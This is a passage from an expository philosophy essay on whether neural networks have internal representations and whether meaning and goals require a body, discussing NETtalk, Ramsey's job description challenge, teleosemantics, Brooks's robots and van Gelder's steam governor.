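# Do neural networks represent the world, and do they need a body to mean things and pursue goals?

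## What is a neural network, and what would it be for one to represent something?

Connectionism is an approach in cognitive science and artificial intelligence that explains or builds cognition with networks of simple units joined by weighted connections. It matured in the 1980s as a rival to the older view that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules, as a digital computer does. Today's deep learning descends from it. Connectionists usually hold that the inner states of their networks represent things, so that a pattern of activity in the middle of a network can stand for a vowel or a face. Some critics hold that these states stand for nothing. Others hold that the states mean nothing to a network that cannot sense or move, or that a system without a living body has no goals of its own. Judging these claims requires some knowledge of what happens inside a network and a reasonably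 strict definition of "represent".

### How a network computes and learns

A unit holds a number, its activation, and passes it along connections to other units. Each connection has a weight. A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative one inhibits it. Units usually fall into three classes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry: input units, which receive the information; output units, where the result appears; and hidden units in between. Units at the same stage form a layer. A receiving unit computes its activation by multiplying each sending unit's activation by the weight of its connection, adding up the products, and putting the total through a function that squeezes it into a fixed range, typically 0 to 1.

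Suppose three input units feed a hidden unit. Their activations are 1, 0 and 1, and the weights on their connections are 1.5, −2.0 and −0.7. The hidden unit also has a threshold, which works like one more weight from a unit that is always on; say it is 0.2. The total input is

(1 × 1.5) + (0 × −2.0) + (1 × −0.7) + 0.2 = 1.0

A common squeezing function is the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^−E), where E is the total input. For E = 1.0, it gives an activation of 0.73. If the second input unit also comes on, the total drops to −1.0 and the activation to 0.27. Units do nothing more than this, and they all compute much the same function, so what a network can do depends mainly on its weights.

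Training starts with random weights and a set of examples, each of which pairs an input with the desired output. The network produces an output, and the training program compares it with the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Backpropagation is the procedure for finding that direction, which is not obvious for weights that don't connect directly to the output layer. Suppose the hidden unit above feeds an output unit through a weight of 0.5, and the output unit produces 0.6 when it should produce 1.0. The error of 0.4, multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid at that point (0.24), gives an error signal of 0.096. Multiplying that signal by the weight of 0.5 and by the slope at the hidden unit (about 0.20) leaves roughly 0.009. With a learning rate of 1, the weight from the first input unit rises from 1.5 to about 1.509. The weight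 from the second input unit does not change, because that unit was off and contributed nothing to the error. Training repeats such adjustments many thousands of times.

### NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, applied this procedure to reading aloud. Their network, NETtalk, takes in a window of seven letters and has to produce the sound of the middle one, without being given any rules of pronunciation. Each position has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. These connect to 80 hidden units, which connect to 26 output units: 21 for articulatory features, such as voicing or vowel height, and five for stress and syllable boundaries. The network has 18,629 weights.

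Early in training, the network produced one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants, which sounded like babbling when played through a speech synthesizer. After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a first-grade child's speech, it got 95% of the sounds right. It got 78% right on 439 new words from the same child, so it had learned regularities that carry over to new text. Its limited storage capacity is further evidence that it learned regularities. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that the weights could hold about 80,000 bits, while the 20,012-word dictionary they also used contained nearly 2,000,000, far too many for the network to store as a list. In a control run on the 1,000 most common English words, a network with no hidden units, its inputs connected directly to its outputs, still reached 82%, compared with 98% for a network with 120 hidden units. The hidden layer therefore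 improved performance, but a network can learn much of English spelling without one.

NETtalk interested philosophers because of what happened inside it. For each of 79 letter-to-sound correspondences (the letter *c* sounded as *k*, for example), Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the activation of every hidden unit. This gave them 79 lists of 80 numbers. They treated each list as a point in an 80-dimensional space and used a clustering procedure to group nearby points. Vowels and consonants separated completely. The vowels then divided by letter, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. Hardly any of this was visible in single units. One unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities at once. Sejnowski and Rosenberg then repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The networks' final weights were completely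 different, but the hierarchy of clusters was the same apart from details.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg's talk of "internal representations" is understandable. If the weights vary from one network to the next and the grouping does not, the grouping looks like the right level at which to describe what the network has learned. But the result is weaker than it may sound, because the output code they designed gives vowels and consonants largely different features. Training a network to produce that code will tend to separate the two inside the network as well, even though the split did not come from the input code, which makes every letter equally unlike every other. Clustering is also a researcher's analysis of recorded activity. It shows that the activity varies with the difference between vowels and consonants, but not that the activity is *about* vowels.

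### Symbols and patterns

A classical symbolic program would store a discrete symbol for "vowel" at some address and have rules that use it. In NETtalk, which has no such symbol, the nearest equivalent is a characteristic pattern across all 80 hidden units, and those same units also carry the pattern for consonants.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the standard description of this arrangement. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit, whereas in a distributed one, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps to code many things. Distributed representations let a network generalize automatically. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training adjusts the connections leading out of the units active in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of those units, so the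 network's estimate that gorillas like onions also rises, even though it has been given no information about gorillas. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training corrects the connections from the units that all apes share, and the liking for onions comes to depend on the units that distinguish chimpanzees. A network with one unit per animal would need an added mechanism to do this. Hinton and colleagues described distributed patterns as one way of implementing more abstract schemes in parallel hardware, with some useful additional properties, and did not think they were abolishing symbols.

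Language models still use units that add up weighted inputs, and training still works by sending errors backwards. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2024) traces their development through word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network learns for each word by predicting which words occur near it. Words with similar uses get similar lists, and the list for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the list for "queen". But each word has only one list, so "bank" gets the same numbers whether it means the side of a river or a place to keep money. Recurrent networks handled context better because they read a sequence in order and keep a running memory of it, but they were slow to train and did poorly with long texts. The Transformer, a design from 2017, processes all the words of a passage in parallel and computes, for each one, how much weight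 to give to the others. A language model is typically a large Transformer that has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Networks have also grown deeper, from one or two hidden layers in the 1980s to between five and several hundred in deep networks, according to a later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

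### Vehicle, content and the possibility of error

In cognitive science, a representation is a part of a system that stands for something, often something outside the system. Representationalism is the view that cognition consists in forming and using such representations. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, defines a representation's *content* as what it is about or conveys about the world. Its *vehicle* is the state or structure that carries the content, such as a neuron, a burst of activity or a mark on paper. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, illustrates the difference with an adding device. One physical state of the device corresponds to the number n and another to m, and when the device passes through both, they cause it to enter the state that corresponds to n + m. The physical states are the vehicles, which do all the causing, and the numbers are their contents.

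As Egan remarks, mappings are easy to produce. Anyone can pair a system's states with numbers or vowels, but the pairing alone explains nothing about the system. Theorists therefore require more of a representation, most often that it can be wrong. Tree rings correlate with a tree's age, and smoke with fire, but neither can be wrong about anything. Martínez illustrates the requirement with a deliberately crude theory on which a state represents whatever causes it. If a red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp cause the same state in a viewer, then on this theory the state means "red, or white under a red lamp" and is correct both times. The theory absurdly implies that a viewer who takes the white wall for red has made no mistake. In the sense used here, then, a representation is an inner state that is about something, can be wrong about it, and affects behaviour because of what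 it is about.

NETtalk is a hard case by this standard. The vehicle would be a pattern of activity across the 80 hidden units, and the content might be that the middle letter is a voiced consonant. The network often confused the *th* of "thesis" with the *th* of "these", which differ only in voicing. A representationalist can describe this mistake as a state that was wrong about voicing. A sceptic can reply that some activity led to an output that did not match the training text, and that the word "about" adds nothing. The recorded activity fits both descriptions. Martínez separates the question of what makes a state a representation from the question of what fixes its content. Labelling the clusters "vowel" and "consonant" offers an answer only to the second question.

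### A complaint about structure

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the most famous attack on connectionism, Fodor and Pylyshyn counted connectionists as fellow representationalists and agreed that the states of a network can have content. But they denied that these states have the inner structure that thought requires. In a classical machine, the expression "A and B" physically contains the expression "A", and a single rule that turns "P and Q" into "P" covers every case. In a simple network, one node stands for "A and B" and another stands for "A". Activity in the first excites the second, but the second is not part of the first. Spreading each node over many units does not help, because a state can have parts that don't mean anything. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks without this structure need not show the systematicity of thought, which is that anyone who can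 think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A classical mind builds both thoughts from the same pieces, whereas a network might be trained to have one and lack the other. They concluded that networks could at best describe how a brain implements a symbolic machine.

Researchers still disagree over whether anyone has met this challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, re-examined a network trained on small artificial languages specifically to be systematic. It struggled with rules only slightly outside its training range, and it behaved unsystematically on many problems inside that range. This result counts against one training method but does not settle what large language models can do. Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that good test scores would not meet the challenge, because Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted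 an explanation of why minds are *always* systematic, and a network that happens to behave well does not provide one. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) is more favourable to networks. It argues that the gap between networks and people remains but is smaller than ever, and that people themselves follow rules less perfectly than the symbolic ideal requires. Both sides assume that networks have representations and disagree about how those representations are built.

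### Three charges that can come apart

The critics discussed from here on either question this or accept it and argue that something else is missing. Their first objection is that a network's inner states do not represent anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Ramsey argued in 1997 that people may attribute symbolic representations to a network, but that these attributions do not help explain its behaviour. The second objection is that inner states have no meaning of their own unless the system senses and moves, a difficulty known as the grounding problem. The third is that a system without a body has no goals.

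These ideas are often grouped together as embodied cognition, the research programme that gives the body a central part in thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* entry distinguishes several strands. One would replace talk of representation altogether, which is close to the first charge. Another ties the concepts a creature can have to the kind of body it has, which is related to the second. Much of the support for the third charge comes from a branch of enactivism, the view that cognition arises from an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. This branch models cognition on the processes that keep a living thing alive. Writers therefore mean different things by "body", ranging from any machine with sensors and motors to an organism that can die.

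If the first charge is true, hidden units merely pass effects along and are about nothing, so a network without a body trivially has no meaningful states. The second charge is that the lack of sensing and moving is to blame, which implies that sensors and motors could help. But if hidden units are mere relays, a camera only gives them more to relay, and that diagnosis is wrong. The first charge also implies nothing about goals. In an example Martínez uses, a person can catch a ball by running so that it appears to move at constant velocity, without working out where it will land. Software might in principle pursue an outcome by some equally simple trick, without a body or an inner model of that outcome.

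Now suppose that only the second charge is true. A robot's inner states are about the cups and doors it deals with, but the states of a network that has only processed text are about nothing, except to the people who read its output. A chess program that has only processed text could still work towards checkmate and adjust to every reply, even if its code for a bishop refers to bishops only for us. Its behaviour would be goal-directed in the ordinary sense, because it would tend towards an outcome and adapt when something got in the way.

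NETtalk can illustrate the third charge. If its hidden patterns really are about vowels and consonants, even though it never heard a sound or moved a tongue, then the first two charges fail. The third may still hold, because nothing in NETtalk aimed at good pronunciation. The training text set the targets, and it was Sejnowski and Rosenberg who wanted them met.

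## Do a network's internal states represent anything, or only respond?

William Ramsey was a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, when researchers there were developing connectionist models. He asked how the nodes in these networks were supposed to work as representations. Ramsey (2007) recalls in *Representation Reconsidered* that he often got only a shrug and the reply "what else could they be doing?" As a philosopher of cognitive science, he later argued that the nodes could easily be doing something else. *Do Connectionist Representations Earn Their Explanatory Keep?* (1997) claims that the usual reasons for calling hidden units and weights representations are inadequate, and that accounts of how networks work would lose nothing if people dropped the word. His 2007 book extends this criticism to much of neuroscience.

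### The job a representation has to do

The book also corrects Ramsey's 1997 paper, which asked whether the notion of representation helps explain anything. *Demands on a representational theory*, the book's opening chapter, argues that the question should be whether a state explains something *by representing*. Suppose a theorist claims that representations cause disease, but uses the word to mean viruses and bacteria. These do explain disease, but they do so by infecting people, so the theory contains no representations, whatever the theorist calls them.

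Ramsey argues that anyone who posits an inner representation has to say what the state does in the system that makes it a representation. He calls this the job description challenge. If a biologist called some structure a pump and, when asked how it pumps, answered that it absorbs a chemical, colleagues would conclude that it was a sponge. Ramsey separates this challenge from the problem of explaining content, and uses a compass to show the difference. The needle carries information about magnetic north because its position depends on it. But the compass works as a representation because people consult it, and someone could fully understand the magnetism without knowing that. Philosophers have mostly worked on the problem of content, which corresponds to explaining the magnetism.

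Nobody reads the states inside a brain or a network, so it is unclear what would make them representations. Positing an inner reader doesn't help, because that reader would need representations too, and the explanation would never end. But if the requirements are too weak, even thermostats have representations. Ramsey does not define representation, because he thinks definitions of it tend to let in too much. The computer scientist Allen Newell, for example, proposed that X designates Y, relative to some process, if the process takes X as input and then behaves in a way that depends on Y. Ramsey objects that his digestion takes in a cold beer and behaves in a way that depends on what else he has eaten, yet the beer does not designate his lunch. He instead looks at what a state does and asks whether that is recognizably what a representation does. He admits that this takes a judgement call,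 and much of the later dispute is about that call.

Ramsey distinguishes four notions of representation, two typical of classical symbolic theories and two of connectionism. He argues that the classical ones qualify as representations. The first, *input-output representation*, comes from explaining a complicated computation by breaking it into simpler ones. Suppose we explain how a machine multiplies by saying that it adds repeatedly. This explanation works only if the inner process is addition, and the process is addition only if its input and output states stand for numbers.

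*Structural representations* stand in for something by sharing its structure, as a map does. Ramsey illustrates them with a toy car on an S-shaped road. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows an S-shaped groove inside the car and turns the front wheels. No mind reads the groove, but Ramsey accepts it as a genuine stand-in for the road because we can't explain why the car stays on the road without mentioning that the two have the same shape.

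Ramsey compares this with a car steered by rods, in which the steering wheel turns the opposite way when something pushes a rod inwards. The rods are *receptors*, states that some condition reliably causes and that pass the effect on. Neuroscientists rely on this notion when they call a cell an edge detector or a face detector. Connectionists rely on it when they label a hidden unit by whatever makes it active. Ramsey's chapter on receptors includes a plot of hidden unit responses in NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud. Connectionists also use the notion of *tacit representation*, in which NETtalk's weights jointly hold everything it has learned about spelling, although no single weight stands for a rule. Ramsey thinks this means only that the weights dispose the network to behave in certain ways, and all sorts of physical states do that. His case against tacit representation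 may be weaker than his case against receptors. Morgan (2013) points out in *Representations gone mental* that a symbol in a classical computer can also be scattered across memory and count as that symbol only because of how the processor reads it.

Commenting on Piccinini's review, *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, Ramsey explained that his conclusion is conditional: *if* connectionist models of this sort are right about the mind, then the mind contains far fewer representations than people suppose, and perhaps no beliefs. None of this is meant to refute connectionism, and experiments have to decide whether these models are right.

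### Dretske's proposal and the firing pin

A receptor that only responds to a stimulus is a poor candidate for a representation, as even defenders of receptors as representations accept. Lightning reliably causes thunder, for example, but thunder does not represent lightning. Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) makes the best-known attempt to say what else is needed, and Rupert's *Representation and Mental Representation* explains that attempt clearly.

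For Dretske, an inner state indicates a condition if the probability of that condition, given the state, is 1. Suppose some state in a farmhand's brain comes on when he sees a cow, but sometimes also when he sees a horse in bad light. The state doesn't guarantee a cow, so it indicates only "cow or horse". Representation must be able to be wrong, and indication in this sense can't be, so Dretske adds learning. Suppose the state sends the farmhand to fetch a milking stool. This pays off with cows and not with horses, so cows strengthen the link between the state and the fetching. The state now has the function of indicating cows, and when a horse sets it off, it misrepresents. Dretske grants that the physical state, not its content, moves the farmhand's legs, but he thinks the content explains why the state became connected to fetching a stool rather than a saddle.

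This is a version of teleosemantics, the family of theories on which a state's content depends on what selection or training has shaped it to do. Appealing to functions leaves room for error, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. Ruth Millikan, another founder of the approach, focuses on whatever uses or "consumes" the state. On her view, the state's content is roughly the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the normal way. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines functions that come from evolution or learning with either of two relations to the world, correlation or shared structure. A standard example is the frog's retina, which has cells that fire most strongly in response to small, dark, moving dots. Researchers called them bug detectors, presumably because frogs use them to catch bugs.

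Ramsey thinks Dretske asks the right question but gives an answer that is too weak. Someone might plant a tree so that its shadow falls on the porch in the afternoon. The planter uses the shadow's dependence on the sun's position to keep cool, not to learn where the sun is. Someone else could use the same shadow as a sundial. So a system can use a reliable response without using it as a representation, and Dretske's conditions don't distinguish the two kinds of use. Ramsey has a similar worry about Millikan, who treats a rush of adrenaline as something close to a representation of danger. He also complains that she never clearly explains what "consuming" a representation is inside a brain.

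His sharpest example is the firing pin of a gun, which Facchin works through in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*. If the pin is touching the round, someone has probably pulled the trigger, so the pin's position raises the probability of a pull. Gunmakers include the pin because of this relation. On a later, looser definition of indication, which only requires raising the probability, the pin therefore indicates a trigger pull and has the function of doing so. But a gun is not a representational system, since the pin just passes a push along.

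One unit in NETtalk's hidden layer responded only to vowels. It came on when the middle letter of the window stood for a vowel, and it helped to switch on the output features that vowels have. On a teleosemantic account, training recruited the unit to indicate vowels, because indicating them reduced the error. Ramsey would say that the unit relays an effect from letters to sounds, as a gun's firing pin relays one from trigger to round. Unlike the pin, which somebody designed, the unit acquired its role by learning, as Dretske requires. That doesn't seem to do much to show that the unit represents vowels, because a firing pin that had settled into place by trial and error would still only relay an effect.

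What the comparison establishes, I would think most readers will agree, is limited to one point: reliable response plus recruitment is not sufficient.

 It leaves open whether something more is true of the hidden unit than of the pin.

### Are maps any better than thermostats?

Sprevak (2011), in his *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, argues that what makes a state a representation, beyond its responding to something, lies in the rest of the system. A cell that responds to edges may be a mere relay when taken alone. But neuroscientists treat such cells as parts of a larger model of the scene, in which their activity stands in for edges in the world, and they explain an animal's success partly by the accuracy of that model. Ramsey accepts the same pattern of explanation in classical theories. Sprevak thinks Ramsey makes a mistake he warns others against, which is to expect a theory of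 how a state gets its content to explain what makes the state a representation. The receptor notion is a theory of content, so it is no surprise that it doesn't explain this by itself.

NETtalk offers some support for this reply, because the distances between its clusters of hidden patterns reflect similarities among letters and sounds. Morgan reports that several philosophers take such distances as evidence that ordinary connectionist networks contain structural representations. The distances also affect the network's output. Hidden patterns that lie close together tend to produce similar sounds, so closeness to familiar words can help the network pronounce a new one. A sceptic might answer that nearby states produce similar outputs in any smoothly working device, such as a dimmer switch, which nobody calls a representation of the light.

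Morgan accepts the comparison with simple devices but uses it against Ramsey. He thinks the best account of structural representation is the psychologist Randy Gallistel's, which sets three conditions. Relations among the states of the representing system must mirror relations in the thing represented; causal influence from that thing must maintain the match; and the system must use the match to guide its behaviour. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as the room gets hotter, so the order of its states mirrors the order of temperatures. Even a detector with two states mirrors something, if only a little. A car's oil light makes fewer distinctions than its fuel gauge, but it is just as much a measuring instrument. Morgan argues that a receptor used in the way Dretske requires also meets Gallistel's conditions, and vice versa. Body clocks, which keep animals in step with day and night,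 qualify on both accounts. The Somalian cavefish's clock fails on both, because after millions of years of evolution in darkness it has a 47-hour period and no longer responds to daylight.

Ramsey's toy car is an awkward case for this argument. Its groove matches the road because somebody cut it that way, and it would stay the same if the road changed, so it is not obviously a receptor. Morgan makes a stronger case that receptors are structural representations, which is the claim a connectionist needs. But plants have body clocks that fit both notions, so Morgan concludes that neither captures what is distinctive of *mental* representation. He looks instead to states a creature can use when the thing represented is absent, as in remembering or planning. A hidden unit in NETtalk might then represent vowels in the same sense that a plant's clock represents the time of day.

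Facchin agrees that the two notions cannot be kept apart but draws the opposite conclusion, that both fail. He criticizes a stricter account by Paweł Gładziejewski, modelled on how people use maps. On this account, the state must share structure with its target, the system must exploit that shared structure, the state must be able to work without causal contact with the target, and the system must be able to detect its errors. Facchin argues that receptors in some existing robots meet all four conditions. He then describes an imaginary smoke alarm on the ceiling of a building where fires produce heavy toxic fumes that stay near the floor after the flames are out. The alarm can't detect these fumes, so an engineer adds a capacitor, which charges while the fire burns and then keeps the bell ringing. A longer fire produces more charge and more fumes, so the charge tracks the fumes without any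 contact with them. A timer and a heat-sensitive strip correct false alarms by shutting off the bell if no heat arrives. The capacitor now meets Gładziejewski's conditions, but Facchin thinks it plainly just powers the bell and doesn't represent the fumes.

This case is less clear than the firing pin. An engineer might naturally describe the charge as the alarm's estimate of the remaining fumes, and would need to mention the fumes to explain the capacitor's size. Facchin replies that the error-correcting circuit doesn't change how the capacitor works, so it is hard to see how adding it could turn the capacitor into a representation. That is a fair point against the fourth condition, but it doesn't settle whether the capacitor was already a representation. Marc Artiga takes the liberal option and argues that detectors in animals, plants and even bacteria are genuine representations. Facchin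 also considers the suspicion that a test every candidate fails must be a bad test, and answers that his argument doesn't apply to input-output representations, so some candidate may still pass.

### A user and an audience

Inman Harvey, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had raised a related complaint before Ramsey's paper. Words and traffic lights represent things because some people use them to tell other people something, and the same sign can mean different things in different communities. Harvey's *Untimed and Misrepresented* (1992) gives the formula "P is used by Q to represent R to S". Anyone who claims that P represents something should be able to name Q, the user, and S, the audience. A programmer who calls a variable "pop_size", for example, uses it to represent the size of a population to herself and other readers of the program. Connectionists seldom say who the user and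 audience are inside a network.

Harvey allows one respectable way to fill in the blanks: divide the network into modules and treat them as communicating. In a three-layer network such as NETtalk, P would be a pattern of activity in the hidden units, Q the input layer, S the output layer, and R perhaps the fact that the middle letter is a voiced consonant. He thinks *Distributed Representations*, the 1986 chapter by Hinton and colleagues, makes sense when read this way. But the observer chooses where to divide the network. Grouping half the hidden units with the input layer and the other half with the output layer would be equally valid, and the "messages" would then be different. There are 2^80 ways to assign the 80 hidden units to the two groups, about a million billion billion. The layers are not natural modules either, since natural modules would have many connections inside them and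 few between them, whereas all 18,320 of NETtalk's connections between units run from one layer to the next. Harvey concludes that "this network contains internal representations" is shorthand for "I propose to divide it like this".

There is a reason to make the cut between layers, though. NETtalk's 80 hidden activations completely determine its output, whichever letters produced them. If the cut runs through the hidden layer, the hidden units on the far side still depend on the activations of all 203 input units, so far more numbers have to cross it. This difference comes from the wiring and doesn't depend on the observer. It weakens the charge of arbitrariness for simple layered networks, but much less for networks whose connections run in loops, which may have no such bottleneck.

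A more basic worry is that the formula begs the question. Harvey took it from public language, where users and audiences are people. If representation requires people by definition, then nothing inside a network could ever qualify, whatever the facts about networks. Harvey avoids this by letting modules fill the roles, but the formula doesn't define "use" or "audience" for modules. Teleosemantics is an attempt to do so, and it can be applied to networks because backpropagation adjusts the weights into and out of the hidden layer together, so that what one side produces suits what the other side does with it. Harvey presents the formula more as a challenge than a proof. He writes that anyone with a different criterion should state it and explain how one symbol can mean different things to different communities.

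### From information to truth

The philosophers Dan Hutto and Erik Myin, who defend a radical form of enactivism, argue that even if a module uses a state because of the information it carries, the state does not thereby have content. A state carries information when it varies reliably with something else. To have content, it must present things as being a certain way, so that it can be true or false. Naturalistic theories start from covariation and must explain how a state can then be true or false. Hutto and Myin call this difficulty the hard problem of content.

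It is not obvious that functions provide the missing step, since a heart that stops pumping fails to perform its function without getting anything wrong about the world. Functions also may not settle what a state represents. If a frog snaps at a drifting pellet, its retinal state may have falsely represented the pellet as a bug, or correctly represented it as a small dark moving thing. In the ponds where frogs evolved, the two descriptions mostly applied to the same objects. Dretske argues that success settles the matter, because the frog benefits from its targets being bugs, not from their being small, dark and moving. This makes "bug" the better candidate, but it is not decisive for someone who doubts that the state represents anything at all.

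Rupert thinks the critics are asking for the wrong kind of justification. Hutto and Myin assert that "Bits of the world do not indicate other bits of the world", but he replies that Dretske defined indication mathematically, and that a scientist may define a relation, intuitive or not, and then see whether it helps to explain behaviour. This is a good defence of indication but a weaker one of content, since Rupert accepts that a theorist can't call just anything content. His own proposal is that detectors become mental representations when they help to produce intelligent behaviour in a system, partly because of what they detect, and when their role depends on distinctively cognitive processing. He gives backpropagation as an example of such processing, so NETtalk, which was trained that way, has a better claim to representation than a gun. Facchin objects that Rupert never says what makes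 processing distinctively cognitive. The distinction needs explaining, because predictive coding, now a popular model of the brain, began as a way of compressing data.

Shea argues, more concretely, that content is worth keeping because it explains success and failure. The accuracy of a rat's inner map explains why the rat gets home, and an error in the map explains why it ends up in the wrong place. Similarly, when NETtalk confuses the two *th* sounds, a hidden state that was wrong only about voicing would explain why the output was close to the right sound rather than quite different. Facchin replies that the firing pin passes this test too, because a gun whose pin doesn't match its trigger goes off at random. He adds that some beliefs, such as mild overoptimism, help people because they are false, yet are surely still representations. The gun is the more serious objection, but Shea can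 partly answer it, because he looks for systems that reach an outcome from a range of inputs and in varied conditions. A gun does one thing in response to one movement, while NETtalk pronounces *c* correctly in many words, including some it was never trained on. This difference is real, but it seems to be one of degree.

In *The explanatory need for mental representations in cognitive science*, a reply to Ramsey's original paper, Von Eckardt (2003) argues that the need for representations depends on the kind of explanation sought. Neither connectionists nor their rivals need them to give a *possible* explanation of an ability, which describes how a system could manage it. Both quite probably need them to give the *true* explanation, but nobody can show this just by examining the explanation's form. If she is right, Ramsey cannot settle whether hidden units represent anything by pointing out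 that a connectionist can describe them as relays, nor can his opponents by describing them as a map. Either side would have to find out what a particular network does with its states.

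## Can a network control behaviour without representing the world?

One way to find out what a controller needs representations for is to build one without putting any in and see what it can do. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started doing this in the mid-1980s. His robots ran on simple hand-designed circuits, not trained networks, but they encouraged other researchers to evolve networks as robot controllers. Some philosophers took the results as evidence that much intelligent behaviour needs no inner model of the world.

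### Layers instead of a world model

Brooks was reacting to robots such as Shakey, which engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built between 1966 and 1972. Shakey worked in a cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting. One program turned the camera image into a symbolic description of the room, another used it to plan a series of actions, and the motors carried out the plan. The philosopher Michael Wheeler, in *For Whom the Bell Tolls?* (1994), points out how much Shakey's surroundings helped. Its rooms held only a few blocks, and almost nothing moved. The blocks' faces had different colours so that the camera could find the edges. In a busier place, the description soon goes out of date. The robot then faces the frame problem, which is to work out after every action what has changed, what has stayed the same, and which of the changes matter. Rules for picking out the relevant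 facts don't obviously solve this problem, because the robot then has to pick out the relevant rules.

Brooks's robot Allen had a ring of twelve sonar sensors and three layers of control. The *avoid* layer treated each sonar reading as a repulsive force, stronger for nearer objects, and drove the robot in the direction of the combined force. With only this layer running, Allen stood in the middle of a room until somebody walked up to it, and then moved away. The *wander* layer generated a random heading about every ten seconds and combined it with the repulsive forces. The *explore* layer selected a distant open place and steered the robot towards it while suppressing the random headings. Brooks added each layer only when those below it worked. The layers ran at the same time, with no central description of the room to keep up to date.

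Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, roamed the halls of MIT collecting empty drinks cans. Its arm controller monitored the wheels and started reaching when they stopped turning. In a classical design, another module might instead have sent the controller a symbol meaning "can within reach". Herbert's hand closed when something broke a light beam between its fingers.

Allen's avoid layer seems to be what Ramsey calls a receptor, a state that merely passes an effect on. The explore layer is harder to classify because, when obstacles pushed Allen off course, it measured the detour and corrected for it, and so kept track of a destination that the sonars might no longer detect. This approach, which became known as behaviour-based robotics, did not rule out every kind of representation. Wheeler describes a robot by Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues in which one layer continually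 mapped the direction and distance of the obstacles around the robot. The map showed obstacles only from the robot's current viewpoint and was used only for steering, whereas Shakey's model was a general description that any of its programs could use.

### The steam governor

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder suggested that cognitive scientists should model the mind on an eighteenth-century steam engine instead of a digital computer. An engine that drives machinery has to run at a constant speed even though the load and the steam pressure vary. James Watt solved this with the centrifugal governor, a vertical spindle that the engine turns, with two hinged arms that have metal balls on their ends. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the throttle valve. Less steam gets through and the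 engine slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

For a given engine speed, this equation describes how the arms move:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, and the left-hand side is the acceleration of that angle. The engine's speed is ω, and n is the gearing between engine and spindle, so nω is the speed of the spindle. The first term on the right is the centrifugal effect, which raises the arms. The second is gravity, which pulls them down, where g is the strength of gravity and l is the length of the arms. The third is friction at the hinges, which resists movement in either direction, where r is the strength of the friction.

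If the speed stays constant, the arms eventually settle at a fixed angle. The acceleration and the friction term are then zero, which leaves cos θ = g / (l(nω)²) for arms that have lifted off the spindle. For arms half a metre long, the angle is about 39 degrees when the spindle turns 48 times a minute and about 57 degrees at 57 turns a minute. But the equation of motion gives the arms' acceleration rather than their angle, so while the speed is changing, the angle also depends on the arms' angle and velocity a moment earlier. The angle also sets the throttle, which affects the engine's speed. This mutual influence is called coupling. *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers* (Wheeler, 1993) describes it mathematically as a variable of one system appearing as an outside influence in the equation for the other.

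Van Gelder compared this with a computational governor, which would run through a list of steps:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they are the same, go back to step 1. Otherwise, measure the steam pressure and calculate the change in pressure needed and the throttle adjustment that would produce it.
4. Adjust the throttle and go back to step 1.

This device needs states that stand for speed and pressure, and parts that pass these states to one another. Van Gelder argued that Watt's governor does the same job without measuring, calculating or representing anything, and that cognition may be more like the governor.

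In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), Bechtel answers that the angle of the governor's arms does represent the engine's speed. He thinks a representation needs something it stands in for and something that uses it as a stand-in. The valve cannot respond directly to the flywheel's speed, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that could move the valve. Van Gelder had objected that explanations of the governor never mention representation. Bechtel replies that an explanation doesn't need to use the word if it depends on one state standing in for another, as he thinks this one does.

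Van Gelder also had two objections based on the equation, but neither seems strong. The first is that the arms lag behind the engine, so their angle matches its speed only when the engine is running steadily. Bechtel replies that a representation can be late or partly wrong. The lag also helps to explain a known fault of governors, which can make an engine speed up and slow down repeatedly because the valve is responding to an earlier speed. The second objection is that angle and speed continuously determine each other, which van Gelder considered too subtle a relationship for the notion of representation. But a driver who eases off the pedal after looking at the speedometer changes the speed, which changes the reading, and the speedometer still represents the car's speed.

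Bechtel's standard may be too easy to meet, since Ramsey's firing pin also puts the pull of a finger into a form that the round can respond to. Bechtel does call the arm angles very low-level representations, and he allows that dynamicists may be objecting to more elaborate ones, such as concepts. Van Gelder, writing with Robert Port in 1995, conceded that the states and attractors of dynamical models could have "a representational status". (An attractor is a state, or a repeating or bounded pattern of states, that a system tends towards.) Hutson (2021), in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, builds on this by arguing that a brain can use attractors, including chaotic ones, to stand in for aspects of the world. So the two sides disagree less about dynamics than van Gelder's comparison suggests.

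### Wheeler's argument and the Sussex experiments

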